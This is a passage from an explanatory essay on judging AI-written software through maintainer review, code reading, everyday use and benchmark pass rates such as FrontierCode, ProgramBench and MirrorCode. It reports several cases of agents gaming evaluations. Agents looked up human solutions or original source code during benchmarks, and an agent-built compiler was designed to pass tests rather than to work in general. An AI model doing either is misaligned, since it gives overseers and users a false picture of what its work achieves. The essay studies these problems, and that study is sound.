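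Some weak specifications are easy to catch automatically. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post by a developer who added another language to Bursuc and colleagues' collection, describes a script that fails any submission for which the prover had nothing to check. The developer had once made that mistake. For subtler cases, Vempaty and colleagues recommend turning the specification into a small program and testing it with both right and wrong answers. The leap-year rule should accept "yes" for 2000 and reject "yes" for 1900. The faulty rule for the largest number would accept 0 as the answer for 5, 3 and 7, which would reveal the fault. The check covers only the wrong answers somebody thinks to supply, but they are testing a line or two of logic instead of the whole program.

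## The case for code review and everyday use

A specification can require a leap-year function to return the right answer, but it is much harder to state in logic that the next programmer should be able to understand the code. Some engineers therefore judge software by how people respond to it. Some consider it adequate only if the people who must maintain it would accept it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR [pull request]?" Others care more about whether people have relied on the software for a while. "I want somebody to have used the thing," Willison wrote in May 2026.

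There is a good case for having maintainers judge AI-generated code, because they do most of the later work on it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent-written code. The true share may be lower, since an agent that leaves no trace in a project's history can look like a person. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) tells engineers at the AI company Modular that AI-assisted work should be "understood, validated, and owned just as deeply as work written by hand".

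### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to answer this in August 2025. For its *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent never saw the developers' tests, and METR threw out several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

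On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's researchers examined 15 of its changes closely and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other faults such as code that was hard to read. One of the four didn't do its main job properly, despite passing the tests.

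The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the test-passing changes ready to merge, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had originally taken on average. A change could therefore still be useful even if it wasn't mergeable. However, the sample was tiny, both projects have unusually strict standards, and the model is now several generations old.

The researchers had made those judgements themselves. For a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 code changes written by AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. The changes were attempts to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

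The gap varied widely by project. After an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the automated pass rate exceeded the maintainers' acceptance rate by 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed half the time. It was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates extend beyond the data, and that the study can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

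The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They didn't know which changes these were when they reviewed them. A maintainer's rejection is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and it would be unfair to expect maintainers to accept 100% of an AI model's changes.

### How FrontierCode scores a maintainer's decision

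Asking maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow and, on this evidence, inconsistent, so FrontierCode has them write down their standards in advance. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They separated blockers, which would stop them merging a change, from lesser requirements such as style. They also gave each requirement a weight.

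The benchmark checks different requirements in different ways. The table applies its main methods to a repair of the one-line leap-year function:

| Requirement | How FrontierCode checks it | For the leap-year repair |
|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs hidden tests | 1900 gives no and 2000 gives yes |
| Nothing else breaks | Runs the project's own build, style checks and tests | 2024 still gives yes |
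| The agent's new tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail | A test for 1900 qualifies, but a test for 2024 does not |
| The change is no larger than necessary | Limits which files and how many lines may change | The agent leaves the rest of the calendar alone |
| The code suits the project | An AI model compares it with written criteria | One clear condition, not a list of special years |

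A change that fails any blocker scores zero, even if its style is perfect. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the requirements it meets. For example, a change that clears the blockers and misses only style requirements worth 15% of the total scores 85%.

Each author tests the criteria by playing a lazy programmer and trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, to check that it passes.

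One task shows what these criteria can catch that ordinary tests can't. The agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both lines currently go to the same place, so a user sees the right message. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go there and the second won't. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged it and asked for a fix later.

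Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should work out for itself. If the instructions mention a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, for example, the agent should fix both. The new version separates the models much more clearly:

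| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the changes cleared every blocker, since no change can earn more than 100%. The real share is probably higher. If the changes that cleared the blockers earned 85% of the available weight on average, they would make up about 54% of all changes. The score is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. FrontierCode also scores only the agent's first submission, whereas a person can revise a change after a maintainer rejects it.

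Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin. When it launched the benchmark, it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them. That precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the blockers are reasonable.

### What Lattner found in the C compiler

Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, read the source code and history of the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote at Anthropic. Much of it was impressive, as were the compiler's test results. The agents had organised the code well, in a conventional structure, from the first major commit and had documented the main parts well. Lattner compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team.

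But Lattner also found design choices that seemed intended to pass the tests rather than to solve problems generally. A person writing a compiler usually looks for a rule that covers a whole class of programs. An agent can instead add just enough code to pass the next failing test, and the pass rate rises by the same amount either way. Lattner concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite, and thought the project's bug reports confirmed this.

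Reading the code can reveal this sort of fault early. The tests could show that the compiler handled the programs in the suite, but its design gave Lattner a reason to expect trouble with other programs. He also recognised techniques from GCC and from LLVM, another established compiler project, and saw nothing new in the design, which a pass rate could not have shown. A lack of novelty is not a defect in a compiler, but it matters to anyone who takes the project as evidence that agents can design unfamiliar software.

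Few projects will get a reviewer with Lattner's experience, and his review was one expert's judgement of a compiler from February 2026. Other people could at least check the prediction against the compiler's bug reports.

### When agents extend their own code

Maintainers care about design because it affects how much work the next change takes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents have to build on their own designs. It gave agents 20 programming problems divided into 93 stages. At each stage, an agent received new requirements and extended the code it had written before, without seeing its earlier conversation or the tests.

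In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files, then in JavaScript and C++ as well. Later the tool must recognise patterns in the structure of code, make automatic corrections, and support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes `.py` directly into its file search can pass every test at the first stage but must restructure the program at the second stage.

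None of the 11 models solved a whole problem. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 17.2% of the stages. Without the carried-over tests, that figure rose to 21.5%. It passed all the tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly described at 53.8% of the stages. So at about a third of the stages, it passed these tests but failed a new test of something else, such as an edge case or error handling. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

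The researchers also tracked two measures of code quality. The simpler one, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. The other, structural erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity has accumulated in a few complicated functions. It starts with cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. The leap-year function that looked up century years in a table had two `if` statements, so its complexity is 3. The researchers then give each function a "mass":

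mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and five 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The others have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 100 in total. Erosion is therefore 200/300, or 67%, close to what many of the models produced.

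Erosion increased in 80% of the runs, and verbosity in just under 90%. The agents' code was 2.2 times as verbose as code in human-maintained projects. The quality of 20 of those projects, tracked over time, stayed about the same. Agents told to write cleaner code started with better code, but it deteriorated just as fast and passed no more tests.

It is less clear that the deterioration caused the failures. Opus 4.6 had both the highest success rate and the most eroded code of any model. The average cost of a stage nearly tripled between the start and the end of a problem. This may be because messy code is harder to change, but larger programs also cost more to change. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents leave maintainers with increasingly awkward code than it is that such code soon stops working.

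### How much use is worth

As agents became more reliable, Willison stopped reading every line they wrote, even for software that other people depend on, and felt guilty about it. But Willison defends judging code by use, since managers in large organisations have always relied on code they haven't read. If another team provides a service that resizes images, Willison would read its documentation, try it on some images and start building on it, and would look at the code only if something went wrong.

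Willison points out a weakness in the comparison, which is that an agent doesn't earn a reputation or have to answer for its mistakes as a team does. Each time unread code turns out to be fine, people also become more likely to trust the next piece when they shouldn't. Willison therefore wants evidence that somebody has used the software. For a large company buying a system to manage customer records, the standard would be that at least two other giant companies had used it successfully for six months.

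Those six months are much stronger evidence than one developer's two weeks. A program that fails in 19% of uses still has about a 5% chance of running 14 times, once a day for two weeks, without a failure. Two weeks without a failure therefore rule out only very unreliable software. If two companies each have 1,000 people who use the system 20 times a day, they will use it 5 million times in six months (125 working days). A fault that affects one use in a million would then have a better than 99% chance of appearing.

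Everyday use can also expose problems that nobody thought to specify. Vendetect crashed on a project that had two files whose names differed only in capitalization. The project's developer probably didn't know this was an edge case.

But these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use, which is often false for edge cases. A calendar that shows only today's date and treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year would be right every day from 1 March 1900 to 28 February 2100. Users could not notice the fault in those two centuries, but a single test for 2100 would reveal it. Everyday use also reveals a failure only if someone notices it. People see a crash at once, but a payroll error of a few pence can go unreported for years.

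It also matters who takes the risk while the evidence accumulates. Willison doesn't object to unread AI-written code in a personal tool, where a bug hurts only its owner, but he calls it "grossly irresponsible" to build software for other people that way. A company can reduce the risk to others by using the software itself first, as Anthropic did with the Rust version of Bun.

### Bug fixes in ArtCraft

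The number of bug fixes made once many people use a program may be a rough measure of its quality. A small team used agents to start ArtCraft, a set of open-source apps that imitate commercial software such as Photoshop and Microsoft Office. According to Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026), Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch studied the first 13 apps in a paper submitted on 4 December. They found that agents generated nearly all of the initial code, but people outside the team later did most of the work. Bug fixes made up 30% to 40% of all commits and pull requests, up to twice the initial share in 70 popular projects from before the AI era. The researchers take this as a sign that the generated code needed more repair.

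They may be right, but the figure alone doesn't show it, because the number of fixes depends on how many people are looking for bugs. Suppose two programs each start with 100 bugs and receive 150 commits for other work. One has a handful of users, who find 20 of the bugs, and the other has thousands, who find 80. If each bug takes one commit to fix, fixes make up 12% of the first program's commits and 35% of the second's. The first program still has 80 bugs, while the second has 20.

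ArtCraft attracted this kind of attention. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 2,075 people outside the project who reported issues in the first 12 days of its public history. The first-wave apps each had about 300 commit authors within six weeks. The older projects took about three years to reach that number, so far fewer people had probably worked on them at the same age.

The counting rules also affect the result. Sobania and Briesch counted every commit in a bug-fixing pull request as a fix, so a developer who repairs one bug in five commits adds five fixes. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) instead searched commit messages for words associated with bug fixes. It found them in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, 1.32 times the rate for human commits in the same projects. That puts the human rate at about 42%, higher than ArtCraft's. The two methods are too different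 for a direct comparison, and a fix share means little unless readers know how fixes were counted.

That larger study also gives reason to doubt that more fixes mean worse code. Developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, though results for other agents varied. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to the same file was less likely to be an agent's than chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, because the previous change may not have caused the bug. Some of the agents' fixes were also presumably repairs to human code.

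A better measure for ArtCraft would trace each serious bug to the change that introduced it and adjust for the number of users. The study doesn't separate the fixes by who made them, so it can't show whether people were fixing agents' bugs or the reverse.

### Missed faults and too much code

The experiment with AI-written assertions showed that reviewers miss many faults, and experienced maintainers do too. When Cognition prepared the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, it checked its model solutions against the changes that the projects had merged, and the two ended up different in 80% of tasks. Many of the differences may be harmless, but Cognition reports that it frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged code. In one case, an agent found a security flaw that the project's reviewers had missed.

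Disagreement among reviewers is harder to deal with than error. If maintainers accept only 68% of changes that their own projects have already merged, a rejection may depend on who reviewed the change. A second reviewer would help, but would also double the reading.

ArtCraft shows how impractical that has become. It had 2.6 million lines of Rust after 12 days of public history. At a careful pace of 200 lines an hour, reading it once would take more than 13,000 hours. To finish within those 12 days, about 137 people would have needed to read for eight hours every day, while contributors kept changing the code. When news sites covered the project in October, outside commits and pull requests rose from 500 to about 1,500 a day within four days.

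One response is to automate checks for the concerns that maintainers usually raise. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), wants Claude's production code to meet a higher standard than human code. Anthropic enforces this with strict style checks, tests, daily fuzzing, and automated review and restructuring. Cherny warns that without these measures a team can end up with hard-to-maintain code.

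People still have to decide which code to read themselves. For the clinic's appointment system, a good place to start is the code that controls who can open a patient's record. A mistake there could stay hidden through months of ordinary use, because staff who can open too many records have little reason to complain. One engineer can read 1,600 lines carefully in a day, which may well be enough to cover this code.

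## How much a high pass rate shows

An engineer who reads 1,600 lines a day will never read most of a large codebase, so the evidence about the rest is often a test pass rate. If the rate is 98%, the software may be nearly finished, with a few details left to fix. Or it may not work, because the failed tests cover behavior that somebody thought worth testing.

A high pass rate can't show by itself that software is correct, partly because the rate depends on which tests people wrote. The one-line leap-year function passed five of its seven tests, or 71%. If the tester adds 93 ordinary years such as 2025 and 2026, the function passes 98 of 100 tests but still fails the same two.

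### From single checks to a whole product

Software that has to do many things can fail often even if each thing rarely goes wrong. Suppose a web product must pass 32 checks, and each passes 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 32 pass is 0.98³², or about 52%. For all 32 to pass 95% of the time, each would have to pass 99.84% of the time.

The same formula makes small improvements in a high pass rate look dramatic. If each check passes 90% of the time, only 3% of builds pass all 32. Raising that rate to 98% multiplies the number of perfect builds by 15.

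Failures in software are seldom independent, since one bug can make dozens of tests fail. An average pass rate therefore doesn't show how many builds are perfect. If 100 builds each undergo 32 checks, a 98% pass rate means 64 failures among the 3,200 checks. Those failures could all come from two builds that fail everything, leaving 98 perfect builds, or from 64 builds that fail one check each, leaving only 36.

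Even a program that passes every test can fail on other inputs. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of the inputs people give it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if all *n* tests pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 1,000 tests, that limit is 0.3%. By the same formula, 400 random years miss the fault in the "divisible by 4" rule 5% of the time.

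This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that nobody adjusted the program to pass them. Neither was true of the 60,624 tests that the Rust version of Bun passed on Linux. Bun's developers had not drawn the tests at random from real use, and the agents had repaired the code until it passed them. The formula's limit on the failure rate, about one in 20,000, therefore doesn't apply.

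### ProgramBench

Hidden tests remove one of these problems, because an agent can't adjust its program to pass tests it never sees. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, used them to find out whether agents can rebuild complete programs. The researchers, at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, chose 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. The benchmark works like this:

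1. An agent compiles the original program, which then serves as the oracle.
2. An agent explores the program and its source code, and writes tests that record what the program prints, which files it creates and whether it reports an error. It measures coverage and adds tests for code it hasn't reached.
3. The researchers discard any test that the original fails, even occasionally, and any that a dummy program passes. This matters for partial scores, because without quality controls the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average.
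4. The agent under examination receives only the compiled program and its documentation. It can run the program as often as it likes but can't read the code inside it. It chooses its own language and design, and has six hours.
5. The agent submits source code and a build script, and the hidden tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. There are 248,853 tests in all, with a median of 770 per program.
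6. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes and nobody has found cheating. The researchers also report how many tasks reach at least 95%.

The agents have no internet access. When the researchers allowed it in a separate trial, AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks for cheating, usually because the agent had looked up the original source code.

In the first results, from May 2026, none of the nine models resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs, or 3% of the tasks. The time limit rarely caused these failures, because the agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. With GPT-5.4, the agent averaged only 16 model calls and 33 cents per program.

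Passing all 770 tests is a strict standard. If each test independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, all of them would pass only 46% of the time.

The first complete success came within a week. Lieret (2026) reported on 12 May, in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, that GPT-5.5 had solved the same task at two settings, writing C at one and Python at the other. The program was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters. Opus 4.7 failed 19 tests on it because of two small bugs, one of which made colour names case-sensitive, according to besthub.dev's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*. Someone who saw only the score could easily have assumed there were 19 separate problems. GPT-5.5 also reached 95% on 26 programs.

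Later scores are harder to compare. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it sometimes passed requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so a score listed for Fable 5 would have been little evidence of that model's ability. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page on the next version by the testing company Vals AI, lists a score of 7%, third among 66 models. This appears to be a ProgramBench result, because the stated margin of error, 1.81 points, is what 14 successes in 200 tasks would give. Aggregator sites have reported about 19% of tasks fully solved and 70% nearly solved, but they take these figures from separate leaderboards, so the two may not describe the same model or settings.

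Yang, Lieret and colleagues advise using the share of tests passed only to compare models. They warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share doesn't reliably track how much of the program works. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. They may be shorter partly because they use compact languages such as Python, and partly because the agents left out features that the tests barely covered.

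Passing every test wouldn't make a program a full replacement for the original. It could still behave differently on untested inputs or run far more slowly, since the tests don't measure speed. Some critics also question the tests themselves. John Yang told Snorkel AI in an interview that a model scoring 80% with all its code in single Python files would be a meaningful result, but that people could ask for more.

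### MirrorCode and the 2,001st test

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, also requires agents to rebuild programs from their behaviour. It has 25 target programs, including interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists. The agent can see and run some of the tests, while Epoch AI holds back an average of 34%. A solution must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test.

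The agents get far larger budgets than in most benchmarks. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. For the current leaderboard, agents write the 15 medium and large programs, usually each in both Go and Ada, and get three attempts of up to seven days.

The best-known result is Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations.

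Missing even one test counts as a failure under MirrorCode's own rule. Yet Epoch AI presents gotree as a task that AI can already solve and explains the missing test in a footnote, where it calls the result near-perfect. Whether that is fair depends on the user. A biologist who changes date annotations every day could run into the fault every day, while one who never changes them might not notice any fault. If the 2,001 tests were a random sample of a user's work, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate for that work was at most about 0.24%.

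The agent may also deserve less credit for the other 2,000. The target programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code during training and might be remembering it. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have helped but did not dominate the results.

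### How near the near misses are

Gotree is one program, but a high score just short of complete success turns out to be common. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, gave agents a product description, a list of the interfaces that the software must offer, and an empty folder. The team, from Gradient Data, McGill University and elsewhere, derived 17 tasks from real open-source projects in six programming languages. Hidden tests decide the result, and a task counts only if all of them pass. The researchers tried 18 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it, once on each task, which made 306 runs:

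| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 134 |
| Passed at least 99%, but not all | 23 |
| Passed 95% to 99% | 57 |
| Passed 90% to 95% | 15 |
| Passed less than 90% | 26 |
| Produced no complete test result | 51 |

Of the 121 submissions that failed after full testing, 95 had passed at least 90% of the tests. Of the 214 submissions that scored 95% or more, 134 (63%) had passed every test. Another 51 runs failed without a complete result. In most of them, the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything.

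The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, completed 15 of the 17 tasks. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. The same model in OpenCode, a rival agent program, completed only 12 tasks, but it passed an average of 99.7% of the tests per task, compared with 99.8% in Codex. With one run per task, the three-task difference may be mostly luck, and strict scoring magnifies that luck because a few failed tests make a whole task count as incomplete. The first 11 tasks also came from well-known projects, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be on unfamiliar ones.

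A benchmark's easiest checks can make the gap look larger than it is. *GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, Beihang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tests agents by having them build 47 browser games. It uses two kinds of check. Source-level checks inspect the code without running the game, and most of them only search the text for a pattern, which could appear in a comment. Behavioural checks open the game in a browser, set up a position, perform an action and compare the result with the expected one.

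The researchers divide the behavioural checks into prerequisites, such as whether the game starts, core requirements and extras. Strict success means passing every source-level check, every prerequisite and every core requirement. Across nine models, the average pass rate on source-level checks was 97.7% to 99.6%, while strict success ranged from 14.9% to 55.3%. Since the source-level checks say little about whether a game works, the behavioural checks make a fairer comparison:

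| Model | Source-level checks | Behavioural checks | Strict success | Strict success if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 93.2% | 55.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.6% | 90.4% | 51.1% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.9% | 91.3% | 44.7% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 98.3% | 70.6% | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The last column is a rough estimate made by multiplying each model's pass rates for an average game, with about seven source-level checks, two prerequisites and eleven core requirements. All four models did better than this estimate, so their failures must have been concentrated in some games, leaving others with none. Even so, 21 of the best model's 47 games did not meet the requirements.

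The results for complete web products are closer to the simple arithmetic. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that Replit uses to choose its models. Replit's customers build software by giving requests to an agent. In the benchmark, an agent builds 17 products modelled on widely used software, through 241 successive feature requests. A second agent then operates each finished product in a browser to carry out its test plans. There are 544 plans, an average of 32 per product, and a product passes only if all its plans do.

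The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. If failures were independent, 52% would. Rounding and the products' different sizes could explain much of the gap between 52% and 65%, so it is only weak evidence that failures tend to occur in the same builds. No model with downloadable weights delivered a working product.

Across three releases of one model family, the share of working builds on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. On the simple arithmetic, raising the average pass rate from about 90% to 98% would be enough to produce that rise in working builds. Customers now get a working product about half the time instead of almost never, but this doesn't mean that the models became 18 times as good at each feature.

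Replit and the investor Georgian both have a commercial interest in the subject. According to Georgian's *Vibe Check*, the firm helped build the first ViBench and later led a $400 million investment in Replit. Replit has published eight of the products and the grading software, so outsiders can check part of the work.

Agents do much worse when they have to add features to large existing business systems. Lv (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, presents 43 such tasks, with 750 points that experts checked. Most combinations of model and agent software scored between 52 and 78 out of 100, but the best, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, fully completed only 14% of the tasks. Besides unfinished parts, the main problem was that agents built parts without connecting them. In a clinic's system, for example, the cancellation form and the calendar could each pass their own checks even though cancelling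 an appointment didn't free the slot.

### What one failed test can mean

Software that passes 99% of its tests can reasonably be considered nearly finished. Opus 4.7's version of cmatrix had two bugs, and fixing them would have eliminated all 19 test failures. Gotree's fault affects one niche command. METR estimated 26 minutes of repair for test-passing changes, which is extra work but hardly a reason to discard them. People also often release software with known bugs, and few established programs would pass every test an outsider could write.

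A strict standard also becomes harder to meet as the suite grows, because every additional test is another chance to fail. With thousands of tests, some will probably concern behaviour that almost nobody needs. The same program might pass a suite of 32 checks and fail a suite of 770. It is therefore misleading to compare the 65% from ViBench 2.0 with single-digit results from ProgramBench as if they measured the same thing.

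Software can pass most of its checks and still be unusable if the failed test covers an essential function. GPT-6 Astra built a game called *Diner Dasher* in which the player serves customers by dragging with a mouse or a finger. The game passed every source-level check, every prerequisite and every extra, but when Zhang and colleagues tested it with real dragging, no customer got served.

Some failures are worse because the user doesn't notice them. If cancelling one appointment sometimes deletes the patient's other appointments, the clinic may not find out until the patient arrives for one of them. Even if this were the only failure in a thousand tests, it would be reason enough not to install the program.

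A few failures can also come from a design that won't extend to harder cases. This may have been true of the C compiler that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

So somebody has to look at the failures. That is usually much less work than reading the code, since a 99% score on 770 tests leaves about eight failures. It helps to group them by cause, then ask what a user would lose in each case and whether the fix would be confined to a small part of the code. Readers can't do this if the score is published without the list of failures.

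### Strict, partial and weighted scores

Suppose a clinic has 100 tests for its booking system, 20 of which concern layout. It decides in advance that failing any test of bookings or patient records means a score of zero. It gives the layout tests 10% of the total weight between them, or 0.5% each. Three versions of the system might then score as follows:

| What the version gets wrong | Partial score | Strict result | Weighted score |
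|---|---|---|---|
| Five layout tests | 95% | Fail | 97.5% |
| Cancelling one appointment deletes others | 99% | Fail | 0% |
| Nothing that the tests cover | 100% | Pass | 100% |

The partial score ranks the dangerous version above the untidy one, and the strict result is the same for both. Only the weighted score ranks them as the clinic would want.

Choosing the weights is difficult. One sensible approach is to multiply how often a failure would occur by how much harm it would do each time. If a layout fault wastes five seconds on each of 200 printed pages a day, the clinic loses about 17 minutes a day. A deletion that happens once a day may lead to only a few minutes of phone calls, or it may make a patient miss an urgent treatment, and no formula can convert that harm into a number of badly printed pages. Users will also disagree about the weights, as the two biologists would about gotree.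 If the supplier chooses the weights after seeing the results, it can give the failed tests very little weight.

FrontierCode uses weights of this kind, together with blockers that reduce a score to zero. GameASG-Bench has a simpler version, in which failing an extra doesn't prevent strict success. Other benchmarks score whole features. In Vibe Code Bench, run by Vals AI, an agent tests a web application by carrying out workflows, and each workflow passes if more than 90% of its steps do. A 20-step workflow can therefore pass with one failed step, though a 10-step workflow can't. Even if the failed step is the one that saves the user's work, the feature still counts as built. Vals AI reports that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test, even by this more lenient standard.

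In *NL2Repo-Pro*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) specify large software libraries feature by feature and arrange the features in layers by dependency. They argue that a single verdict on the whole task does not show how much of a library works, and that a test pass rate can overstate it. Scoring each feature separately helps with both problems, at least for buyers who know which features they need.

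The choice of score can change which model looks best. In GameASG-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol passed a higher average share of the behavioural checks than Claude Opus 5 (91.3% against 90.4%), but Opus 5 completed more games (24 against 21). The differences are small and each model built each game only once, so neither ranking is very reliable.

Readers should also check which runs a score includes. When Zhang and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 30 turns, it finished only 10 of 47 games, and 7 of those achieved strict success. That is 70% of the finished games but 15% of all 47. With 120 turns, it finished every game and 18 succeeded, or 38%. Counting only finished games would make the 30-turn limit look better, although it produced fewer working games.

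### Which score predicts usefulness

These benchmarks measure whether software passes tests, but none includes data from people who use it afterwards. To find out which scoring method best predicts usefulness, researchers could take several hundred AI-built programs and score each one strictly, with partial credit, and with weights fixed in advance. They could then give the programs to people who don't know the scores and record, over several months, how often each program fails, how much harm the failures cause and how long a developer takes to fix them.

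The sample would have to include many programs with similar partial scores but different kinds of failure. Otherwise the three scores would mostly rise and fall together, and the experiment couldn't be used to tell them apart. The partial score would be a good guide if programs at 99% usually needed half an hour of repair, but not if many of them needed a new design.

Replit may already have some of the necessary data. *Partial Routing* (2026) reports that Replit uses ViBench alongside online A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of its agent. Replit could check whether the versions with higher strict scores also lead more customers to keep using what they build, and whether partial scores predict this any better.

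How much a high pass rate shows probably depends on who receives the software. A developer who has the failed tests and can repair the code may get most of the value from a program that passes 99% of its tests. Many of Replit's customers don't write code, so a product that can't save an order is of little use to them, even if it passes the other 31 test plans.

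## Whether the tests themselves are sound

A developer who sets out to repair the last failed test may find that the program is right and the test is wrong. Tests can also err in the other direction and let a faulty program pass. Suppose the instructions for the leap-year function give the calendar rule and nothing else. Its tests could then be unsound in four ways:

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
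| The tests are too weak to reject wrong code | They try only 2021 to 2024 | "Divisible by 4" passes |
| The tests reject correct code | They call a helper function, `is_century`, that the original programmer happened to write | A correct function without that helper fails |
| The tests check behaviour nobody specified | They expect an error for years before 1582 | A function that follows the instructions fails |
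| The agent could know or look up the answers | The tests and a solution have been on GitHub for years | An agent can pass without working out the rule |

Weak tests and leaked answers raise a score, while the other two faults lower it. A suite with all four can therefore produce a believable score because the errors offset each other.

### Tests too weak to reject wrong code

In the early 2020s, researchers often measured AI models' programming ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding out how much wrong code passes these tests. EvalPlus generates many more inputs and compares each program's answers with a reference solution's. Using about 80 times as many tests lowered models' scores by up to 28.9%.

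One HumanEval problem is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a Python set to remove duplicates, which can change their order. The order happened to stay correct in HumanEval's own tests, so the solution passed. But when both lists were 6, 8, 1, it returned 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. EvalPlus also found mistakes in about a tenth of HumanEval's reference solutions, so the answers used to judge the code needed checking too.

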